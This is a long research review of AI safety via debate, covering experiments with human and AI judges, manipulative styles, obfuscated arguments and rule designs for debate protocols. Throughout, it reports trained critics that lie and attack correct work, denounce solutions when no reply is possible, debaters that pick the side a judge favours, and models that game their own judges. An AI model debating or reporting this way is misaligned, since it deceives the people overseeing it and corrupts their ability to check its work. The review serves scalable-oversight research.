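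A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. He pointed out real gaps, but he also picked at the wording of problems and insisted in bold type that Alice's errors were catastrophic.

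The team accepts some of this because only Alice's first answer is kept after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as his attacks teach Alice to give correct solutions.

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, shows that a judge's accuracy and how well it rewards honesty can differ widely. They trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems, and the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solutions kept improving anyway, though these were single training runs.

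A judge who is right less often can reward honesty better, because the reward only has to be higher for right solutions than for wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right, and a judge who has heard a harsh critic accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. This judge is correct only 42.5% of the time but is four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. A judge who accepts everything is correct 70% of the time but rewards right and wrong solutions equally.

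The DeepMind paper also cites Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by sampling up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and keeping the one that did best with the judge. This resembles a dishonest debater choosing the most plausible of several falsehoods. On ten problems, when only the judge was used for selection, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed that effect, but optimising the critic as well made little further difference.

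The DeepMind team, Wells and colleagues, and Gould and colleagues all used mathematics or code, where a judge can often check whether an argument is sound. The DeepMind researchers warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell merely plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective tasks.

### Debaters who know the judge's outlook

A debater can fit its answer to the judge's beliefs only if it knows or guesses what they are. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments on questions of opinion, models with that knowledge often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour.

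The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then described a judge designed to clash with that belief. For example, if a model had put doing one's duty above retribution, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and win, then asked which side it wanted to defend.

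The description had a significant effect in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 in each). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they faced no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The models had no training for this, only an instruction to win.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description, but its verdicts suggest that the choice of side mattered a great deal. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it judged each question 24 times, with different models arguing each side. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced the verdicts. One side may also have had the better case on some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should lie to a client about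 their certifications.

In either case, a debater that could predict which side the judge favours would win most of its debates by choosing that side, and training on those verdicts would reward the prediction more than the arguments. Rewarding the quality of the arguments might also fail to favour sincerity. When GPT-5-chat compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own belief, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

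## How strongly do prior beliefs sway real judges?

A debate can help a judge by supplying facts the judge lacks or by overturning something the judge already believes. Supplying facts should be easier, since there is no prior belief to overcome.

The best-known early successes of debate involved judges who lacked facts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The judges started close to guessing at random and had no prior belief about the text for debaters to overturn. Debate beat consultancy in both experiments, and human judges reached 88% accuracy in the 2024 one. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the gain probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage.

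### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 to find judges with strong opinions. They chose 68, half of whom held mainstream scientific views. The other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

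These people judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two debaters or a single consultant for three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite web pages that included misinformation. The judges saw only its arguments. Each format produced 448 sessions, with these results:

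| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues highlight a 15.2-point benefit for judges with mainstream views, but that is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Much of it comes from consultancy making those judges less accurate. For the sceptics, the same difference was 4.7 points and wasn't statistically significant.

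The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. A person's views on vaccines and the origin of the virus evidently barely predicted whether they would get these particular claims right. So the sceptics didn't, as a group, start with a false prior about the question under debate, and comparing them with the mainstream group can't show how debate affects a judge who does.

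A judge's own first answer is a better guide to the effect of prior beliefs. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate led 61.5% to the right answer if their initial confidence was below 40, 50% if it was between 40 and 70, and 33.3% if it was above 70. For consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, the figures were 53.6%, 46.5% and 41.9%. Consultancy may therefore have corrected confident mistakes more often than debate did, but no difference between the formats was significant.

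Under Bayes' rule, confident people should change their minds less often if their confidence is justified, but these judges' confidence mostly wasn't. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.272 before the debates, so their priors were slightly worse, as probabilities, than having no opinion. After debate, their score improved to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 because the judges became more confident without becoming more accurate.

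A single consultant could also strongly influence these judges. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of judges switched if the consultant was right, and 51% switched if the consultant was wrong. Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer 60% of the time when the consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for sceptics. Most of these judges had opinions about the pandemic, but their opinions about a specific claim were quite easy to change.

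The study probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised the task, though they started with about the same accuracy and so didn't know more about the claims.

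### AI judges with borrowed opinions

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate their human judges by prompting it with a participant's age, politics, education and answers to survey questions about COVID-19. After debates, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had access to the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

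Debaters who knew the judge's opinions did no damage, which is mildly encouraging. But they had less to exploit than a debater in an open debate, because they couldn't pick a falsehood to match those opinions.

The personas seem to be a poor model of how beliefs sway people. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the corresponding human in 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. With a persona, it matched 67.2% of the mainstream group's verdicts and 64.8% of the sceptics'. Giving the AI judge a description of a person's beliefs made it more accurate, but not more likely to agree with that person.

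To see whether their findings held outside medicine, the researchers had AI judges assess 184 claims about climate change. As with COVID-19, consultants arguing for the right answer raised the judges' accuracy, and consultants arguing for the wrong one lowered it sharply. Debate gave steadier results in both subjects. No people judged the climate claims, so the results don't show how debate affects someone with strong views on climate change. About 79% of the claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would have scored about 79%.

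### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues took the opposite approach in their October 2026 study. They chose ten little-known topics, including mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and exascale computing, because they wanted judges with weak prior beliefs. Of the 507 participants, 261 judged alone and the rest also took part in group discussions.

Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true. The other said that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally prefer the second. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude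 Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

| Format | Judge's general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

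In this study, unlike the one on COVID-19, judges' general beliefs made a large difference to their answers before the debate. Those with a false general belief picked the true statement only 20% of the time. Debate more than doubled that figure, but it was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028), but the separate rises for the two belief groups were not. Debate led 19 judges from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 from the right answer to the wrong one.

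The arguments must account for most of the judges' improvement. Random guessing the second time would also have raised accuracy, from 41% to 50%, but it would have made about half of the 38 initially correct judges change their answer, and only 4 did.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% come from 92 and 80 people, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance between groups that small. The change in accuracy from before to after favours debate more clearly, but the debate judges started 10 points lower and had more room to improve.

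Carro and colleagues then tested whether a corrected belief carries over to other questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s policy, for instance, they chose between two accounts of an air accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question. The rise wasn't significant, and the uncertainty interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%.

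The researchers note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% after the ordinary debates and suggest that the benefit transfers. The evidence for that is thin, because the interval for the difference between the two formats extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other. The apparent gain also came entirely from judges with a false general belief, who rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, while judges with a true one fell from 73.2% to 70.7%.

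### Debate protects true beliefs more than it corrects false ones

Overall accuracy combines how many mistaken judges a format corrects with how many correct judges it misleads. These matter separately here, and the published figures from the two studies with human judges are enough to calculate both.

| | Judges who were wrong at first and ended up right | Judges who were right at first and ended up wrong |
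|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy in either study. Its advantage was that judges less often gave up a correct answer. When a lone consultant argues for a false answer, a judge who believes the correct one hears no defence of it, whereas in a debate the opponent defends it.

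This helps judges whose priors are sound more than judges whose priors are wrong. In both studies, most of the judges who started out wrong were still wrong after the debate. However, false general beliefs did not make individual mistakes noticeably harder to correct. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate corrected 13 of the 36 mistaken judges who held a false general belief and 6 of the 18 who held a true one, about a third in each case. Judges with false general beliefs ended up less accurate because far more of them had started out wrong.

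Neither study measured how strong the arguments were, so some of the judges who stayed wrong may have heard a weak case for the truth and been right to stick with their prior. Sticking with a prior becomes a problem if it also affects how strong the case seems. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026, *Cognition*) conclude that people's prior beliefs affect how good they think an everyday argument is more than the argument's actual quality does. Carro and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that prior beliefs drive evaluators' judgements.

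Suppose a judge's odds are 2 to 1 against the true answer, and the honest debater makes a case with a likelihood ratio of 3. The judge's odds should become 3 to 2 in favour of the truth, or 60%. If the judge's prior belief makes the case seem only half as strong, the odds become 1.5 to 2, and the judge gives the truth only a 43% chance. The prior has then counted twice, in the starting odds and in the judge's reading of the evidence, as it probably did for Lombrozo's students who misremembered how common a disease was.

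Some discounting is legitimate, because a debater can invent facts, but the doubt should shrink if the opponent lets those facts stand.

### AI judges with a belief in their instructions

AI judges are awkward to test in the same way because they often pick the right answer before a debate. Without instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote a general belief, sometimes true and sometimes false, into each model's standing instructions. Each figure below is the share of 198 verdicts that were right.

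| Judge | Given a false belief: before and after debate | Given a true belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |

The same kind of debate made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate and GPT-5.2 less accurate. GPT-5.2's fall is too large to put down to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's fall, from 13.1% to 8.1%, amounts to ten verdicts and wasn't significant (p = .13), so it is better described as a failure to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still wrong about four times in five.

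GPT-5.2's results are hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Under the rule, two judges who agree on how strong the arguments are should update in the same direction, even if they start with different beliefs. But GPT-5.2 moved towards the truth when its instructions gave it a true belief and away from the truth when they gave it a false one. Either the assigned belief changed how it interpreted the arguments, or it was doing something other than weighing them.

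One possibility is that the judge was playing its assigned role more accurately after the debate. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from the general belief behind its statement, to keep the two sides from drifting into agreement, so a transcript makes it obvious which statement fits the judge's assigned belief. When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 picked the true statement in 33 verdicts before the debates and abandoned 28 of them afterward. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 23 of 26. These reversals look like corrections of first answers that didn't fit the role, although the data can't confirm this.

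The researchers raise a related concern about their instructions, which told the judge to respond authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Models could treat these instructions as conflicting and resolve the conflict in different ways. The table would then partly reflect how models follow instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

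Under consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it started with a true one. Each change was significant on its own. As with the human judges, a lone adviser moved it further from its starting point than a debate did, whether its belief was true or false.

Debate also didn't reliably help models that had no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was just short of significant, and the other three large models barely changed. Three small open models all got worse, and the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

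For the small models, the order of the arguments could matter more than any belief. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B, with a true belief in its instructions, was right 94.8% of the time in the first case and 29.3% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect. A debater facing a judge like Gemma would gain far more from speaking first than from matching the judge's beliefs.

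### Why people improved and AI judges mostly didn't

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. The AI judges probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debaters had little new information to give them. Judges assigned a false belief were wrong only because their instructions told them to hold it.

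The explanation fits the early successes with hidden texts, and it would also fit the human result, because people knew so little about these topics that the debate was largely informing them. Human judges with a false general belief rated their confidence in their first answer at only 61 out of 100 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief reported 83. So the human experiment shows that debate can overturn weak false beliefs, but it provides little evidence about firm ones. The closest evidence on those is Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate corrected a third of the mistakes people were confident about.

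Carro and colleagues also consider whether debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, and the small open models may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. But people did improve, even though the gap is presumably widest for them.

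They list other limitations. They wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. The questions were difficult only because they were obscure, whereas the tasks that most need oversight involve long chains of reasoning. Because each debater had a fixed statement to defend, the results don't cover a debater that searches for the falsehood most likely to persuade a particular judge.

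### When an AI judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges that had all the information they needed. The judge saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle with a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Only the debates included a critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Like the MCC, it penalises a judge who approves everything. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two.

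| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as testimony to summarise.

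The gains came from correcting what amounts to a bad prior about the proposed solution. Judges that heard only the solution's author tended to approve the solution, whether or not it was right. In the three successful pairings, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Unlike the other two successful judges, Opus 4.5 had leaned toward rejecting solutions, and its largest change was to accept more correct ones. A good critic can apparently help both judges that are too trusting and judges that are too suspicious.

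A judge can check an argument about code or logic for itself, but it can only compare a claim about 1970s aviation policy with what it remembers or with the beliefs its instructions assign it. This may be why AI judges changed their initial beliefs so little in the factual debates.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are only enough to support a hypothesis. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so a general difference in ability could explain some of the pattern.

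### Persuasive style

The debaters in all these experiments argued more or less straightforwardly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side argues manipulatively. Using four detective stories with known solutions, they had one AI model accuse the culprit and another accuse the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty.

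The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles. One style kept returning to information introduced early on, to exploit people's tendency to anchor on it. The other three used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. The evidence stayed the same, and the debaters weren't allowed to invent facts.

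Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, earning a small bonus if they were right. Using a manipulative style shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the style and how often they chose it when its opponent did. A side that would normally win half of its debates would therefore win about 59%. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant, since each rests on only about 80 people.

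This experiment measures rhetoric, not prior beliefs. The researchers had dropped confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, from their list because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. They also didn't ask judges whom they suspected before the arguments began. The innocent suspect was equally plausible in every version of a story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that plausibility from other influences. About half of all verdicts were right, which might mean that a carefully chosen false suspect is hard to rule out, or only that the cases were hard.

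The 8.6 points also come from debates selected for their effect on AI judges, and unselected manipulative arguments might have had a smaller effect on people. Before showing a debate to people, Liu and colleagues tried it on six AI judges. They regenerated it unless the rewritten arguments moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and moved none away. A debater could do something similar by testing its arguments on a model of the judge, and in that situation the selected sample is the relevant one.

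Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same order in every version. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so perhaps the stories where it spoke first were easier.

Only about 30% of people could say which side had argued in a biased way, and 11% could name the style. Those who identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people may be more likely to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

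Of the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. Physical evidence comes closest to settling a detective story, since a motive can usually be found for either suspect. This is only a correlation, though, and people who were better at solving mysteries may just have been more likely to look for physical evidence.

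The researchers told their models to argue manipulatively, so the experiment can't show how often a debater would do so unprompted. In the training experiments on mathematics, critics began using harsh and emphatic language without being told to, because it helped them win.

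## Which debate rules reduce the hold of a wrong prior?

A judge relies on the prior for whatever they can't check, so the most direct remedy is to narrow the disagreement to something they can check. In the Monty Hall debate, the honest debater could list the three places the car might be and what the host does in each case. If the rules require the dishonest debater to object to one line of that list, the debate narrows to a question such as "If the car is behind door 2, which door does the host open?" A newcomer who is 90% sure that switching makes no difference can still answer that correctly.

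### Narrowing the dispute to one small claim

Barnes and colleagues turned to this idea after free-form debates failed. Their dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most compelling part of their case, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Under the new rules, each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims and then objects to the other side's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the final round.

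In a transcript from Elasky and colleagues, a checkable claim helped an AI judge correct its mistake. The judge had approved a faulty program after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. In the debate, the critic argued that the program failed on a star graph, a network in which one point connects to all the others. The judge worked through that argument, built a test input that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

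Ambiguous wording can still let a dishonest debater avoid refutation. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7), with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the debater counts no prime twice, but the second range contains only 7. A debater who can choose the meaning after seeing which claim the opponent attacks always has a reply.

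Cross-examination stops a dishonest debater from waiting to choose what an ambiguous claim means. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim, so the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the copy always gives the claim the same meaning, the honest debater knows which meaning to attack. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Experimenters can't copy people, so Barnes and colleagues suggest questioning a teammate who has read the debate only up to that point.

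In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which allows arguments too long to write out if each step can be checked. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several physics debates, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in accuracy.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

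Narrowing the dispute helps only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, though nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors but can't say which half of the claim is false without finding them. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look different, but they believe they can build less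 obvious examples for every physics question they studied.

In general, a debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those two claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim in the same way gives four claims with one false, then eight with one false, and so on.

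After ten splits there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. The low detection rate also hurts honest debaters with long arguments. Suppose a judge gives odds of 1 to 4 on the conclusion of a sound 1,024-step argument, then checks ten steps and finds them all correct. This result is certain if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it has one flaw, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.01 and the judge's belief stays at about 20%. To reach even odds, the judge would have to check 768 steps.

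A judge can't identify a dishonest argument by its length alone, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect. If a judge is 98% sure of each of 30 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 55%.

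The judge can't check every claim. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, a debate that splits each claim into q parts, d times over, ends in q^d claims. With two parts and 20 levels, that is more than a million.

An honest debater may recognise the trick from experience, but Barnes and Christiano worry that the debater couldn't convey this to the judge. They conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

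*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way for the honest side to win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then dispute one of those probabilities. In the RSA example, the estimator could put each half of the dishonest claim at about 50%. The prover also doesn't know which half is false, so it has no good way to show that either number is wrong.

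The guarantee assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities assigned to its steps don't change the conclusion. Suppose a true answer depends on all 1,000 steps of an argument, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability. Each estimate is almost right, so the prover has little to dispute, but together they imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. If a counterintuitive truth has only such arguments, its defender can't establish it, and the judge has to rely on the prior.

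### The judge's mistakes about small claims

Even when the debate narrows to one small claim, the judge may have a wrong prior about that claim. In the Monty Hall debate, the dishonest debater would rather argue about a different claim, which most newcomers accept: that two closed doors with nothing to tell them apart must each have a 50% chance of hiding the prize. Barnes and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, and such a debater would choose this one.

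*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the assumptions that someone would have to defend to argue that debate makes a system safe. Most of the team works at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to their post about the paper, the sketch covers a system that does alignment research inside an AI company, where a few mistakes are acceptable. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* acknowledges that systematic human error is one weak point. Asking several people can average out random errors, but not an error they all share.

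UK AISI suggests a rule for cases where the judge is wrong about a small share of claims and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a limited share of small claims, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after he does. As in cross-examination, a saved copy of Bob decides which answers to overrule, so Bob can't base the choice on what happens later in the debate.

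Letting a debater overrule a small share of claims protects against false arguments that depend on the judge's errors, but it also makes true arguments harder to defend. Suppose there are 10,000 possible small claims and Bob may overrule 1% of them, or 100. If Alice's argument uses 20 claims, Bob can overrule all of them and still have 80 left. To be safe, Alice would need about 101 separate arguments with no claim in common. One reply to the post raises a similar worry, that all the claims relevant to a question may together be a tiny share of all claims.

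UK AISI also warns that a limit on errors means little unless researchers specify which claims it covers. People may be right about 99% of the small claims in ordinary life, while trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to the other 1%. Researchers could test judges on the claims where trained debaters' arguments end, but they would need to know the right answers, which is hard on the questions that most need debate.

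According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. On this view, average accuracy isn't enough, and judges also need testing on the worst claims a debater could steer them to.

AI judges can be too ready to accept plausible answers even when no debater is steering them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model against its own verdicts, without giving the judge a correct answer for comparison. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Training could exploit a judge in the same way on a small claim that the judge can't check and can assess only by its plausibility.

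### Paying debaters for changing the judge's mind

A judge can keep the prior without rewarding debaters for agreeing with it. Instead of a win, the debater's reward could be how far the judge's belief in its answer moved:

reward = log₂(posterior ÷ prior)

A debater earns 1 point for raising the judge's belief in an answer from 20% to 40%, but nothing for defending an answer if the judge's belief in it stays at 80%.

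Scoring debaters by log₂(posterior) − log₂(prior) doesn't change how they should argue in an assigned debate. The judge fixed the prior before anyone spoke, so the rule subtracts the same constant from every argument's score and the best argument stays the best. In an open debate, the constant depends on which answer the debater chooses, so the rule can change that choice.

Take the earlier illustration, in which the judge starts at 80% for the plausible answer and ends at 92% or 57%, depending on which answer the arguments favour. The average rewards are:

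| The true answer is | Defending the truth | Defending the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (80 questions) | +0.03 | −0.76 |
| Counterintuitive (20 questions) | +0.48 | −0.31 |

Over all 100 questions, a debater who always tells the truth averages +0.12, and one who always gives the plausible answer averages −0.04. When this judge rewarded wins, the debater giving the plausible answer earned 100% and the truthful one earned 80%.

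The signs don't depend on these numbers. Let p be the judge's prior for the true answer T, and F the false one. By Bayes' rule, an argument e changes the judge's belief in T by a factor of

posterior ÷ prior = P(e | T) ÷ [p × P(e | T) + (1 − p) × P(e | F)]

When T is true, arguments appear with the probabilities P(e | T). The average logarithm of the factor is then the relative entropy between those probabilities and the ones the judge expected before the debate. Relative entropy measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so the average reward for arguing the truth is at least zero. By a similar calculation, the average reward for arguing the falsehood is at most −p times the relative entropy between the probabilities of the arguments under T and under the falsehood, so it is never above zero. Both results hold for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, including a badly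 wrong one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a debater can earn points by arguing for a false one. Suppose the judge initially gives each of three suspects a one-third chance of being guilty, and the evidence clears one of them. The judge then gives each of the other two a one-half chance, so a debater who accuses the innocent one of those two earns 0.58 points.

The rewards in the table also don't sum to zero, so the two sides' interests aren't strictly opposed. Rewarding debaters for the change in log-odds instead would make the rewards sum to zero. That change is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the rewards would not depend on the prior. In the illustration, the truth would average +0.79 on every question and the falsehood −0.79.

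Barnes and Christiano use a related score, which they informally describe as the amount of evidence for one debater over another. They apply it to the debaters' stated probabilities, because counting wins rewards overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that each of 100 claims is 98% likely, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater gives the better answer on about 98 of them. With a logarithmic score, it gains about 3 points in total on those and loses about 15 on the rest.

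All these calculations assume that the judge weighs arguments correctly, but a wrong prior can also distort that weighing. Suppose the judge gives arguments against the plausible answer a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when it should be 3, but weighs arguments for it correctly. A debater rewarded by the change in log-odds then averages only +0.04 for defending a counterintuitive truth. If the judge used a ratio of 1.4, lying would earn a higher average reward.

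Rewarding debaters for moving the judge's probability could also teach them to look for answers the judge finds unlikely but is easily persuaded of, such as a surprising theory with one striking piece of evidence. A vague prior makes this worse, because a judge who says 1% when they mean 2% gives the debater a full point under the first formula, more than honest argument earns in any row of the table. The experiments described so far rewarded verdicts or stated confidence rather than changes in confidence, so how much debaters would exploit these errors is an open question.

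### Hiding the judge's views, swapping the order and adding rounds

Experimenters can hide the judge's views from debaters, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026, so that debaters can't tailor their arguments to them. This rule is easy to apply, but it hides only beliefs particular to that judge. A debater can already know, for example, that newcomers to the Monty Hall puzzle think the two remaining doors are equally likely. A model in training also learns the judge's preferences from its rewards, as the critic in the DeepMind experiment did when it learned that longer critiques won.

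Carro and colleagues also had both debaters write at the same time, so neither had the last word, and ran each debate again with the positions swapped to balance any advantage from appearing first. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was right about twice as often when the argument for the true statement came first, but rewarding the average of the two orders would still favour the truth, at about 63%. But a judge's wrong prior about the answer affects both orders equally, so averaging doesn't remove it.

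Symmetric rules can also keep one debater from framing the question alone. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack that breakdown. The structured rules therefore require each side to make its own case before objecting to the other's.

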